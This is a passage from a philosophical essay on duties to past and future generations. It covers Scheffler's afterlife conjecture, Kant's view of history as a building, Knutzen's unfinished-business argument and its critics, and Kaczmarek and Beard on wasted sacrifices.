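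Thompson's account lacks those reasons in the case of the forged diary. If Barbara could keep the money without anyone ever finding out, nobody's trust in promises would suffer, but she would still be breaking a promise to Nobel. Someone may object that his right had already served its purpose, since he died believing her and nothing she does now can take that comfort from him. But Nobel wanted there to be a prize, not just to believe there would be one. If his right protected only his peace of mind, Barbara could have satisfied it by lying to him convincingly.

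Theories differ on why promises bind. Some appeal to the recipient's power to release the promisor, and others to the recipient's trust or reliance. Nobel can no longer release Barbara or rely on her, so Meyer has to say that what happened on the mountain is enough to bind her. Scarre, in *Do We Have Moral Duties to Past People?*, also thinks that duties toward the dead are defensible, although he finds many existing answers to the problem of the missing subject unsatisfactory.

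Surviving duties give only limited grounds for continuing the sea wall. If nobody promised the mason anything, nobody breaks a promise to her by stopping work. If the second generation did promise the first to continue, that promise can bind the second after the first has died, but eventually the second generation dies too. Meyer's argument explains how a duty can outlive the person it is owed to, but for a duty to outlive the people who made the promise, someone else must take it on. For old injustices, he appeals to transgenerational legal persons, usually states, whose present members may have a civic duty to support the state in meeting its obligations. The town could likewise hold a duty across generations if its council made the promise in the town's name, but it wouldn't need to have any welfare of its own to do so.

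### An apology for what others did

In February 2008, the Australian prime minister, Kevin Rudd, opened a new Parliament with an apology to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Earlier governments had taken children from their families and placed them in orphanages or foster homes to try to wipe out Aboriginal culture. Rudd's predecessor, John Howard, had refused to apologise, arguing that present citizens took no part in those policies.

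Thompson thinks the usual liberal explanations of such an apology fail. Australians can't be returning stolen gains, because most of them gained nothing from the removal of the children. The apology also can't be just a way to make people feel better. The recipients would probably reject it if they learned that this was its only purpose, since people who apologize are supposed to accept responsibility.

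In Thompson's view, members of one intergenerational community apologise to members of another. Citizens want their state to make agreements that last beyond their own lives, which is possible only if later citizens keep them. Communities whose members have lifetime-transcending interests ought to respect each other as such. A community that fails to do so owes reparation, and if the generation responsible doesn't make it, the obligation passes to the next. The policy was a severe failure of this kind because a family that loses its children can't pass on its language or stories to them, and Thompson bases her theory on such interests. Wilhelm reports that she applies the same principle between countries, so a state that ruins another's environment, and with it the relationships between that country's generations, also owes repair.

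Thompson thinks that present Australians accept responsibility for their country's old wrongs through their representatives, and that people who expect their country to honour its old treaties can't consistently disown those wrongs. Howard might reply that an heir can take over his grandfather's lease without being guilty of his grandfather's burglaries. That is true, but Thompson doesn't say that present Australians are guilty. Her argument is weaker for someone who is willing to let the treaties lapse too.

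Some of the victims were dead by 2008. Meyer thinks people generally have an interest in a good reputation after death, and that the later reputation of victims depends on public recognition that others wronged them. The living can have a surviving duty to provide this recognition through a speech, a day of remembrance or a monument. He calls such acts symbolic compensation because they express a readiness to compensate the dead if that were possible. The acts change the living but don't improve the victims' lives. The dead acquire only a new relation to the living, as a man can become a great-grandfather after he has died.

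### A common good made of separate concerns

Thompson concludes that a community's past, present and future members share a common good. It consists of the practices through which people make and meet lifetime-transcending demands, and the institutions that support those practices. These include archives, honest historians, courts that enforce wills, and governments that keep their predecessors' agreements. People can share this good without sharing any project. For example, a woman who wants the town to finish its wall and a man who wants everyone to move uphill both need successors who will preserve their arguments and not lie about their motives.

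The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intergenerational justice describes a related obligation not to wilfully destroy the practices that make future-oriented projects possible. The living owe this obligation to their contemporaries and predecessors, whose projects and bequests deserve respect, so it doesn't depend on the rights of future people, even though they benefit from it.

No generation can secure Thompson's common good alone. The first generation can honor the wishes of the dead and pass good laws about wills, but it depends on its successors to honor its own wishes. The sea wall also requires more than one generation, but unlike the wall, this good benefits every generation, because each can pursue its long-term aims with more confidence if it has reason to trust the next.

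Many generations hold this interest, but it is still not an interest of the community itself, because each generation's reasons for wanting the practices to continue come from the concerns of its members. Suppose people gradually stopped caring about anything beyond their own lives, without becoming unhappy, and made no further demands. They might still owe something to those who had made demands before the change, but once they had met those demands, Thompson's theory would give them no reason to keep the practices going for the town's sake. As in the merger of the two towns, something would be lost only if the town had a well-being of its own, and her argument does not require that.

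## How the value of present lives depends on later generations

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that even people with no plans for the time after their death usually need something from later generations, because much of what they do now matters to them only on the assumption that others will live after them. *The Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2012) sets out the argument in two lectures, later published in his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By "the afterlife" he means the survival of other people, since he doesn't believe that anyone survives their own death.

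### An asteroid and an infertile world

In Scheffler's first thought experiment, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. Few would be indifferent just because they wouldn't live to see it. If he is right, people care about more than their own experiences. Few would stop to calculate whether the end of all joy outweighs the end of all torture, so he thinks people also care about more than the best total outcome.

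Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and even one found tomorrow would help people for only a short time. He expects the same loss of interest in any project whose success is far off, or whose value comes from benefiting many people over a long period. He is less sure about novels and historical scholarship, although their authors usually have readers in mind. Scheffler agrees that people naturally give up goals they can't reach, but he finds it striking that researchers happily work towards a cure they don't expect to live to see, when the deaths of everyone else would make the same work seem pointless to them.

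The asteroid also kills everyone you love, which would be enough to explain the horror. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a normal life, but no one will be born after them. James describes people as apathetic and depressed, losing interest even in sex and taking little pleasure in music or food. Scheffler assumes only that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

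Such despair could have other explanations. People in the novel grew up expecting humanity to continue, so perhaps they are suffering from shock. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably never have gained the confidence that the others lost. The youngest might also fear an old age with nobody to nurse them. Scheffler thinks they would still regard the situation as a catastrophe even if robots would look after them. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that James's characters hoard goods for their old age, which helps to cause the social breakdown. The novel therefore mixes selfish fears with the reaction that interests Scheffler, so he has to persuade readers of his version with the robots without relying on the novel.

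### Strangers and our own survival

Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and people don't treat this as a catastrophe. In Scheffler's infertility scenario, everyone also dies at the normal time, yet people do consider it a catastrophe. The only difference is that future people, whom nobody knows and who have no identities yet, will never exist. Scheffler concludes that in some respects their coming into existence matters more to us than our own survival.

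Hiller thinks this is a fallacy. In the infertile world, the living die and nobody replaces them, and the combination is catastrophic. He compares this to a traveller crossing a desert without water, carrying a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. Either fruit alone would keep her alive. If the apples rot, she will be fine, but if the oranges then rot, she will die. It doesn't follow that the oranges were worth more, because if they had rotted first, we could say the same about the apples. To compare the value of our own survival with that of having successors, we would have to ask whether people would rather live on indefinitely without successors or die as they do now and have successors. Hiller suspects that many would choose to live on.

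I think Hiller is right about the general comparison, but Scheffler also makes a narrower claim that survives the objection. He says that, given that we will die, our ability to find things worth doing depends more on confidence in humanity's survival than on confidence in our own. The example of the fruit suggests that people may depend on successors partly because they themselves die. A mason who could live for two hundred years could see the sea wall finished herself, and wouldn't need to rely on the unborn.

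Scheffler also imagines a choice between dying sooner while humanity continues and living longer as the only human left on Earth. He would choose to die sooner without hesitation, but admits this is largely because a solitary life would be so bleak. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a variant in which you live to old age and humanity perishes when you die. That removes the loneliness, but your contemporaries still die early, and you might choose to die sooner for their sake. A cleaner test would offer you extra years on the condition that everyone becomes infertile.

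### Valuing and wanting things to last

Scheffler's explanation of these reactions relies on an account of valuing. In his view, to value something, a person must believe it is valuable, be disposed to feel emotions about how it fares, think those emotions are deserved, and treat facts about it as reasons for action. Someone who believes chess is valuable but takes no interest in it does not value it. A woman who values her choir is pleased when it sings well and upset when it might close, thinks these feelings are appropriate, and sees a shortage of tenors as a reason to recruit one. She will normally also want the choir to last. Scheffler finds "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting oneself or others to sustain it.

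Someone who values a choir can't look after it once she is dead, but she can hope that others will. Scheffler describes traditions as practices whose main purpose is to preserve what people value beyond the lifespan of any person or generation. Participants can see themselves as custodians of values that their successors will one day hold. Belonging to a people or a nation can also make the future seem less alien. Members know they won't be there, but they can imagine a world where they would still be at home. Scheffler compares that future to a party that one has to leave early.

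These are lifetime-transcending interests in Thompson's sense, and Scheffler adds that much of the value people find in their present activities depends on them. But valuing something is less closely tied to wanting it to last than his argument requires. A hospice nurse can value her patients' comfort without needing it to outlast her. People may also want something they value to change. A scientist, for example, may hope that her successors will replace her theory with a better one, which in Knutzen's terms is a hope for progress rather than preservation.

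In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) uses this account to explain why people should care whether the chain of generations continues in conditions where human beings can flourish. Greaves, in a review of the book, lists four kinds of reason he gives: interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. We have reasons of interest because our activities depend on humanity's survival, reasons of love because we love humanity, and reasons of valuation because we want to sustain what we value. We have reasons of reciprocity because we and later people depend on each other. They need us in order to exist, and much of what we do is worth doing only if they exist.

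Scheffler calls the underlying disposition conservative, but he thinks it gives people strong reasons to act on climate change. These reasons start from attachments people already have, so he contrasts them with a moral duty to promote the good. That makes them easier to act on, but it also means that someone with few such attachments has little reason of this kind to care. According to Hiller, Greaves thinks Scheffler's best arguments are closer to classical utilitarianism than Scheffler supposes.

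### How much would be lost

The philosophers who replied to Scheffler in the same book mostly accept that people would be distressed, but they doubt that as much would lose its value as he claims. Susan Wolf thinks that comforting and caring for others would remain meaningful. A review of the book, also titled *Death and the Afterlife*, reports her view that people would be disoriented at first but could in time "snap out of it". They would still have reason to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

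Harry Frankfurt argues that people value many things for their own sake. Oxford University Press' *How the Afterlife Matters*, a set of study questions on his reply to Scheffler, gives music, friendship and creative activity as his examples. A quartet's beautiful performance wouldn't be any worse if nobody were alive in a century. Frankfurt also thinks an artist's contemporaries can meet her need for an audience. He suspects that natural selection explains why we want the species to continue, and questions whether the desire is altruistic. Scheffler had already argued in his lectures that explaining a desire by evolution doesn't make it any less real, just as explaining parental love that way doesn't show that it isn't love.

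Brooke Alan Trisel argued in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004), before Scheffler's lectures, that people exaggerate how much meaning would be lost if humanity died out. He thinks they often judge whether something matters by whether it lasts, without noticing that they do. A doctor who cures a child's pneumonia has done what she set out to do, even if there are no people a million years later. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, likewise argues that value and meaning might survive in both of Scheffler's scenarios.

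Scheffler can accept much of this. He agrees that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and he expects friendships to remain important, although friends who had lost their other interests might have less to share. The disagreement is about how much else in an ordinary life would still matter. *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) asks how people ought to react to the end of humanity, rather than how they would. It argues that lamenting it could be appropriate even if nobody's life need be worse overall, because people might find enough other meaningful projects to make up for the ones they lost. A cancer researcher might retrain as a nurse, for example. But this helps only if she can come to care about nursing as she cared about research, and Scheffler conjectures that many people in her position would struggle to care about anything new.

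Scheffler also distinguishes the claim that people would lose confidence in their activities from the claim that the activities would really be worth less. He imagines a drug that gives people in the infertile world a false belief that humanity will continue. They would go back to their laboratories with enthusiasm, but he thinks that before taking the drug they would not regard it as being as good as having real successors. This suggests that we take the value of what we do to depend on whether successors will exist, though he acknowledges that it doesn't prove we are right.

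What kind of interest people have in their successors depends on whether later generations affect only people's morale or also the worth of their work. Suppose an asteroid is on its way and nobody ever finds out. If only morale depends on later generations, the lack of successors doesn't harm people who don't know about it. If the worth of their work also depends on later generations, some of them are spending their lives on things that matter less than they think, and their lives may be going worse without their knowing it. Only then would they have a welfare interest in successors beyond peace of mind. A hedonist would deny that they have this further interest, just as she denies that an unfinished wall can be bad for a mason who has died.

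The afterlife conjecture rests on intuition. No published experiment appears to have presented people with either of Scheffler's scenarios and measured how their interest in their work changed. The nearest study, described by PsyPost, tested whether people who believed in an immortal soul were more likely to accept an end-of-the-world scenario. Participants were told that the study was about personality and the evaluation of scientific articles. The lead researcher, Uri Lifshin, expected people without that belief to feel more threatened, because the scenario undermines their sense of living on. Scheffler likewise suggests that belief in a personal afterlife might make the end of humanity less threatening. But people's evaluations of an article don't show whether they would give up cancer research.

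Hiller cites economic research finding that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, and psychological research finding that many adults develop a concern for those who will come after them. Neither finding settles whether the value of present lives depends on later generations, because a person can depend on later generations and still do little for them, as a shopkeeper can depend on customers he treats badly.

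### Alvy Singer's homework

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler's argument implies that Alvy might have had a point if the end were due soon after his own death. Scheffler guesses that certain extinction in the distant future doesn't trouble us in the same way because we can't fit billions of years into the scale on which we judge what matters. Wolf instead argues that since Alvy has good reason to do his homework although everything will end, people who faced an earlier end would also have good reason to carry on.

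The value of cancer research clearly depends on later generations, because a cure does far more good if humanity lasts another million years than if the last child has already been born. The harder case is the value that each generation's activities are supposed to get from the next generation's. Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in *Boston Review*, finds the demoralisation understandable, but according to Hiller he also compares Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme. If every generation's activities are worth doing only because the next generation's are, then the last generation's activities are worthless, and so are those of the generation before it, and so on back to ours.

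The collapse follows only if the dependence is total. Suppose that each generation's activities have a value of 1 in themselves and gain half the value of the next generation's activities. The last generation's activities are then worth 1, those of the generation before it 1.5, and those of the one before that 1.75. Ten generations before the end the figure is about 1.999, and it never reaches 2, however long humanity lasts. On these invented numbers, the last generation's activities have about half the value they would otherwise have, while extinction in the distant future takes almost nothing from the value of ours. Scheffler could therefore explain why Alvy should do his homework without supposing that we fail to grasp large numbers. But he needs Wolf and Frankfurt to be right that some things are worth doing even if nobody comes after us, because if each generation's activities had no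 value in themselves, every figure would be 0.

### What kind of successors

According to Scheffler's argument, the living and the unborn depend on each other, although the unborn can't use this to bargain with us. If he is right, every generation has an interest in having successors. That includes the last generation, since he thinks that people who knew they would have no successors would still care very much about having them. No generation can ensure its own succession for long, because it can have children but can't make them have children in turn. But the interest belongs to living individuals who have things they want to do, so it gives no reason to think that humanity itself is better or worse off.

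It is less clear which successors people need. In a note, Scheffler asks whether a new species of non-human persons would be adequate successors if human beings died out. He thinks they might be some consolation but not as good as human successors, partly because we couldn't imagine ourselves at home among them. He also thinks most people hope later generations will share their most important values, but want humanity to survive even if those values change in ways they wouldn't welcome.

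Seana Shiffrin traces the dismay to the loss of a general human practice rather than to the destruction of particular projects, according to *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), a set of reading notes on her reply. The title of her reply, *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, suggests that the practice is valuing itself. If so, the choir member could take comfort in distant descendants who had no choirs but cared just as seriously about something else.

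I think what a project needs from later generations depends on the project. A cancer researcher needs there to be later people who can get cancer, whether or not they like her music. Someone who writes a history of Bulgaria's wars needs readers with some interest in the past. The mason needs people who will live on that stretch of coast and want to keep the sea out. A woman who has devoted herself to passing on her religion needs people who will practise it. Her project would fail if the religion were forgotten within fifty years, even if humanity flourished for another million, just as it would if the asteroid had struck.

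This limits how far the argument applies to nations and peoples. Suppose everyone in Quebec knew that their grandchildren would speak only English. Poets who write in French would lose most of the future readers they had hoped for in Quebec, and some might stop writing, but cancer researchers in Montreal would have as much reason to go to work as before. Almost anyone with a long-term project may need later generations to exist, but they need a particular people to survive only if they are attached to it.

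## Projects that take many generations to complete

A cancer researcher needs later generations to continue her work because she cares about finding a cure. Some philosophers think that whether humanity finishes its long projects also matters independently of any one person's attachment to them. Immanuel Kant gave an early version of this view in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784).

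### Kant's building

Kant assumes that nature does nothing in vain, so every natural capacity of a creature will at some point develop completely. Reason develops through trial, practice and instruction, and no one lives long enough to learn to use it fully. Learning this therefore takes a series of generations, perhaps too many to count, each passing on what it has learned. Kant concludes that the human capacities that depend on reason develop fully only in the species.

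Few people now accept the assumption about nature. Without it, Kant's argument shows only that these capacities will take many generations to develop fully, if they ever do. It is also unclear what it means for a capacity to develop fully "in the species". The people of some late generation might each have a fully developed mind, which they owe partly to their predecessors, and then individuals would have the good in question. Or the capacity might develop fully only across many people, as in physics today, where no physicist knows the whole subject. In that case, no individual ever has all of the good.

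Kant's picture of history as a building suggests that he means the former. He finds it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last will be lucky enough to live in the building. Most of the builders didn't know they were contributing to it. In Kant's view, people develop their talents largely because vanity, greed and the desire for power set them against each other, and they don't plan the progress that results.

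Kant argues that this arrangement is puzzling but necessary if a species of mortal rational beings is to develop its capacities to perfection. That explains why nobody could have arranged things otherwise, but it doesn't make the arrangement fair. In *Kant's Theory of Progress*, McCloughan (2003) calls this problem "chronological unfairness" and lists it among the main objections to Kant's theory.

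Whether anyone has treated the earlier generations unfairly depends on how they came to do the work. The last generation does nothing wrong by being born late, and it can't share the finished project with its ancestors. But a ruler who works his subjects to exhaustion on a palace for their great-great-grandchildren treats them unfairly, even if the palace turns out to be worth it. A mason who willingly gave her labour to the town's sea wall has much less to complain about.

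Johann Gottfried Herder, a former pupil of Kant's, had rejected the whole picture ten years earlier. As McCloughan explains, Herder thought that every society has its own standards of virtue and happiness and can live up to them, and he dismissed the idea of a single common human endeavour as fiction. On this view, a Bronze Age farmer was living her own life, not labouring on somebody else's building. This removes much of the unfairness but not all of it, because a mother who lost three children to smallpox would have been better off in a later century by her own standards.

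Kant also says that human beings can't be indifferent even to the most distant age of their species, especially if they can help bring a happier age nearer. If he is right, people who know about the building have an interest in it, in the sense that they care about it. This is some consolation to them, but it doesn't console the people who laboured without knowing about the building.

### Bennett's unfinished story

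Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, thinks it would be a shame if humanity died out soon, even painlessly. He calls human history an exciting story with "some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". But he regards his wish for it to continue as a personal preference, not something that others ought to share. He denies that the happiness of merely possible people gives us a reason to create them. When it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable, he says, it is wrong because an actual person really suffers, and nobody suffers in that way from never having existed.

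Knutzen tries to turn Bennett's remark into a reason that others should accept. He uses extinction as his test case because philosophers usually explain its badness by the enormous amount of future well-being it would prevent. That explanation assumes that adding happy people makes the world better, which Bennett and many other philosophers reject. Knutzen is inclined to accept the explanation as a partial one, but he thinks unfinished business is a further reason why extinction would be bad, which people who reject the assumption can also accept.

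### Continuing and getting somewhere

For Knutzen, the unfinished business consists of goal-directed projects, which have an end that people can approach or reach. His main example is science, whose goal is the systematic comprehension of nature, though he admits that nature or the human mind may limit how far we can get. Art seems to him to have no goal of this kind, so we can't ask whether it would be good for people to finish it, only whether it would be good for them to go on making it.

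Knutzen therefore distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of completing a project or getting closer to completing it. Scheffler's point that people want what they value to last is mostly about perpetuation. The appeal to future well-being is too, since another happy life could always be added.

The value of progress on a project has a limit. Suppose that each generation of scientists explains half of what its predecessors left unexplained. After two generations they have explained three-quarters, and after ten about 99.9 per cent. They never finish, but the later extinction comes, the less progress it could prevent. By contrast, if a midsummer festival is worth 1 unit each year, another thousand years of it are worth 1,000 units, no matter how often people have held it before.

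Partial progress also matters more in some projects than in others. Four-fifths of a dictionary is useful, but four-fifths of the town's sea wall keeps out no water. Progress on the wall is therefore valuable only because it makes completion more likely. Finishing is not valuable in itself either. Knutzen points out that a climber has reason to complete a climb only if doing so is worthwhile in some way, and that nobody has a reason to complete a worthless project.

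He thinks humanity should continue for the sake of non-moral goals, such as knowledge. Preventing hunger may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but it is a reason to feed whoever exists, not a reason to ensure that there will be people to feed. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for humanity to continue.

### What the early runners get

In Knutzen's relay race, the whole team wins, although most of its runners died long before the finish. This partly answers Kant's fairness problem, because the earlier generations can share in the achievement of having built the building even though they can't live in it. Kant himself says that nature seems to have cared more about human self-esteem than well-being, as if people were meant to have the credit for whatever they became.

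But relay runners know that they are in a race. Knutzen says that people win a share through "appropriate participation", and it is doubtful whether someone who invented a better plough to ruin his neighbour participated appropriately in humanity's progress. A person's share also depends on people they will never meet, just as nobody on a relay team wins if the last runner sits down.

Knutzen thinks it would be narcissistic to look at humanity's future achievements and care mainly about one's own tiny share in them. Someone who has contributed nothing to science can still hope that it succeeds.

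### Why meaning and not welfare

Knutzen argues that meaning drives the thought of unfinished business, though he also finds it attractive to say that scientific progress is good because it makes people better off. He relies on Wolf, who distinguishes a meaningful life from a happy one. Parents want their child's life to be meaningful enough, but not as meaningful as possible at the expense of everything else, so meaning is at most a part of the child's good.

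A future can also be meaningful in two ways, through the lives people lead in it or through the history those lives belong to. Knutzen's claim is about the history. Suppose that in a million years culture reaches a point where no important further developments are possible. People might still enjoy friendship, make art and contemplate the quantum world, and their lives could be full of meaning, but their history would no longer be advancing.

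To separate this from welfare, he describes two choices between possible futures. In each choice, average welfare is the same in both futures, and total welfare is higher in the one with less progress. He gives no figures, but invented ones make the structure easier to see:

| Choice | Future | Generations | People in each | Average welfare | Total welfare | Cultural progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
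| First | A | 100 | 10 billion | 10 | 10,000 billion | Little |
| First | B | 40 | 10 billion | 10 | 4,000 billion | Full potential |
| Second | C | 40 | 30 billion | 10 | 12,000 billion | Less |
| Second | D | 100 | 5 billion | 10 | 5,000 billion | More |

Knutzen regards B and D as the more meaningful futures. B is shorter than A, and D is longer than C, so a general preference for longer histories can't explain both judgements. Average welfare gives no reason to choose, and total welfare is higher in A and C. Anyone who thinks B and D are better in some respect must be responding to something else.

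It is hard to imagine A and B as having the same average welfare, though. Taking part in great discoveries probably makes people's lives better, so to keep the averages equal, the people in B must have less of something else, such as comfort or company. Once we picture them as knowing more but enjoying less, B looks less attractive. Someone who thinks only welfare matters will also say that choosing B over A is a mistake, and the cases give her no independent reason to change her mind.

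Knutzen's argument doesn't require B to be better overall. He says that meaning could have some weight even if welfare almost always outweighed it, and he leaves open how to weigh the two. James Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) opposes related views, which add a value of humanity itself to the welfare of future lives, and argues that these values will inevitably conflict. The choice between A and B is a similar conflict. But conflict alone doesn't show that one of the values is unreal, since fairness can conflict with welfare too.

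The more serious difficulty is who would have to make sacrifices for the project. Suppose average welfare in B were 9 because its early generations went without comforts to build laboratories. In Kant's story, the last generation at least gets to live in the building, but the early generations in B might give up welfare for a scientific result that leaves nobody better off. That would be much harder to justify to anyone who hadn't volunteered.

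### A chain of lights

Knutzen himself raises another objection, using a thought experiment in which people stand across a continent holding lights that form a beautiful pattern, which would be visible from space. Nobody will ever see the pattern, and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it, so the exercise is pointless. If scientific progress is valuable apart from anyone's welfare, it may seem to be a similarly pointless pattern, spread across time instead of space.

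Knutzen replies that calling all progress without welfare pointless restates the view he rejects. He also distinguishes science from the lights because science is a collective achievement organised around something of genuine value, people find meaning in taking part in it, and others can understand and identify with it.

The last two differences concern how science benefits people who take part in it or follow it, so they don't show that it would be valuable without those benefits. A better test would remove the benefits as far as possible. Suppose a few bored physicists find a unified theory of the physical forces, take no pleasure in it, tell nobody and die the next day. If their discovery still seems worth something, its value must lie mainly in the understanding. But if the theory existed only as marks on a page that nobody ever understood, the case would be very like that of the lights.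 Knutzen's good may therefore need somebody to have it in mind, even if it doesn't make that person better off.

### A team with no interests of its own

None of this requires humanity to be a moral subject. A runner can want her team to win without believing in an entity called The Team that has a moral status or value over and above its members'. In the same way, Knutzen says, people can want humanity to make progress in science without treating humanity as a bearer of value in its own right. All they need to want is that some future human beings carry the baton further. (He doesn't discuss whether AI systems could carry it for them.)

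On Knutzen's account, it doesn't matter which people do the work or whether any particular person finds it meaningful, though he suspects that enough of them would have to. The work's value is impersonal in that sense, but it isn't remote from human concerns. He contrasts his view with Hegel's, that the purpose of history is for Spirit to become conscious of itself, a goal most people would find alien.

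Kant doesn't treat the species as a subject with aims either. He looks for a plan of nature in history because human beings have no common plan of their own. Both philosophers describe a good that may take hundreds of generations to reach, but neither gives us grounds to say that humanity would be better off for reaching it, since claims about a group's own well-being need a separate argument.

### Masny's reply

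In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (2025), Masny grants for the sake of argument that a whole history can be meaningful in something like the way a life can, and asks what follows if the analogy is close. On Wolf's account, meaning comes from active engagement in projects of worth, and she counts both ongoing activities and tasks with an end as projects.

Masny first concludes that open-ended projects count too. Nobody can finish art in the way that architects can finish a church such as the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, begun more than 140 years ago. Moral projects can also be open-ended. Most countries have outlawed slavery, but people still practise it in secret, and even upholding the laws against it takes constant effort. If such projects make history meaningful, humanity would still have a reason of this kind to continue after completing science.

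Knutzen also argues that humanity can have a reason to survive even if it has not yet begun a project. He accepts that if people had never taken on goal-directed projects, extinction would not have been bad in the way he describes. But he holds that a person without any worthwhile project has a reason to find one. By analogy, a human race that had never attempted science or art would have a reason to start, and therefore a reason to survive long enough to do so.

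Masny's argument about starting is convincing, but it leaves out what was distinctive in Bennett's remark. Suppose one species dies out halfway through a great inquiry, and another dies out just before beginning the same inquiry, with an equal chance of success. On Masny's account, each has lost the same opportunity. Many people would feel that the first loss is worse in one way, because it interrupts a project already under way. To defend that feeling, Knutzen would need to show that an interrupted project is bad in a way that a missed one isn't. The hopes and sacrifices of those who did the first half might explain the difference, but he is sceptical of appeals to past sacrifices and says that his account doesn't depend on them.

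Masny's last point concerns Knutzen's complaint that the appeal to future welfare treats time like space, since it could favour one enormous generation over a trillion smaller ones. Masny imagines one future in which humanity completes science in fifty years and another in which it takes five thousand. Billions of people take part in each, with equal engagement and collaboration, and the only difference is how many work on it at once. He thinks the two futures are equally meaningful, other things being equal. Perhaps gradual progress is better than rapid progress, but then a defender of welfare could equally say that it is better to spread happy lives evenly over time.

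If Masny is right, a project's value doesn't depend on its taking many generations, which it does only because the work is slow. But the two futures differ in fairness. In the fifty-year future, many of those who begin the work live to learn the result. The five-thousand-year future spans about 167 generations of thirty years each, and nearly all of them die without learning it. Someone troubled by Kant's problem has reason to prefer the faster version.

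Masny concludes that reasons based on meaning resemble reasons based on welfare more than Knutzen thinks, because both concern opportunities that extinction would close off. One difference may remain, since a history might at some point become meaningful enough. He allows that Knutzen could reject the analogy with individual lives, but Knutzen would then need new arguments that a history can be meaningful at all.

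### Wasted sacrifices

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that letting humanity die out, even if everyone alive agreed to it, would wrong those of our forebears who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. They are responding to the view that such a unanimous decision would wrong nobody.

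Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, although he has no duty to do so and it shortens his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say that Jeff has wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard generalise that if someone goes beyond her duty, at great cost to herself, and reasonably judges that this will enable another person to achieve a greater good, then that person wrongs her by failing to promote that good.

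Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that the idea of realising the benefits of a sacrifice is ambiguous. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, report that she also denies any betrayal of trust, because trust requires a prior agreement and we have none with the dead. If I give my neighbours a million dollars hoping they will spend it on their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen instead, she thinks they haven't betrayed me.

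Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray a kind of trust, though perhaps with good enough reason. A benefactor trusts people to respond to the moral reasons that her sacrifice creates, which is different from trusting them to follow her wishes. Kaczmarek and Beard also say that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so they don't need to define its "full benefits". Whether we have an obligation depends on how much difference we can make to the sacrifice's worth, how great a burden that would be, and whether we are disposed to bear such burdens anyway.

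For there to be descendants, somebody has to bear and raise children, and a woman who doesn't want any could reasonably say that this is too much to ask for the sake of dead soldiers. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that people can't oblige anyone to make a greater sacrifice than they made themselves. But this limit applies to each benefactor separately. Each of the wall's first four generations gave up 1 unit, so together they might ask the fifth for 4, and a hundred such generations might ask for 100. To prevent this, Kaczmarek and Beard need another limit they propose, that obligations to the past should broadly fit our own long-term interests and our idea of a good life.

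Finneron-Burns also argues that Kaczmarek and Beard's case against extinction assumes without support that there are existential benefits, which people receive by coming into existence. Jeff was already alive when he received part of a liver, but if humanity dies out, the people who would have benefited never exist. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that we are grateful to those who prevented nuclear war, even though many of us would never have been born if it had happened and so can't be better off than we would otherwise have been. They think the best explanation of this gratitude is that existing was good for us. They add that such benefits needn't create duties by themselves, since on their view we owe the duty to the people who made the sacrifices.

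Being grateful to people may not show that they benefited us, because we can be grateful to someone who prevented a disaster without thinking that she benefited us in particular. But in some cases Kaczmarek and Beard could use Knutzen's idea about sacrifice instead of appealing to existential benefits. If a doctor infected herself with a disease to study it, and died, later progress in medicine or biology would make her sacrifice more worthwhile. That could be true even if nobody benefits from being born.

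The argument still depends on whether later events can affect the dead. Someone who agrees with Partridge that they can't will deny that we can make the doctor's sacrifice worse for her, but might accept a surviving duty of the kind Meyer describes. The argument also covers only people who chose to give something up for the good of others. Most of the builders in Kant's story made no such choice, so it gives them no complaint if their descendants abandon the building.

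## Whether the community itself can be the bearer of an interest

Hopes for unfinished work belong to individuals, and the value of a completed science may belong to nobody. The claim that a town, a nation or humanity can itself be better or worse off goes further. The sea wall is a poor test because the fifth generation gains 10 from it. A better test is a project that leaves every generation worse off.

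Say the town's charter also commits it to measuring the position of one faint star for ten generations, to find out how it moves. Each generation spends 1 unit of well-being on the work, and the tenth gets back 0.5 from the pleasure of learning the answer. Someone might argue:

1. The town has an aim, which is to learn how the star moves.
2. Achieving this aim leaves no generation better off on balance.
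3. Achieving it is nevertheless good for someone.
4. So it is good for the town.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. The discovery might be good for an astronomer who becomes famous, even though her generation loses on balance, or for sailors in another country. If we stipulate that no such person gains, the town is the only thing left that the discovery could be good for, and whether the argument succeeds depends on whether its premises are true.

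### Whether the aim is the town's

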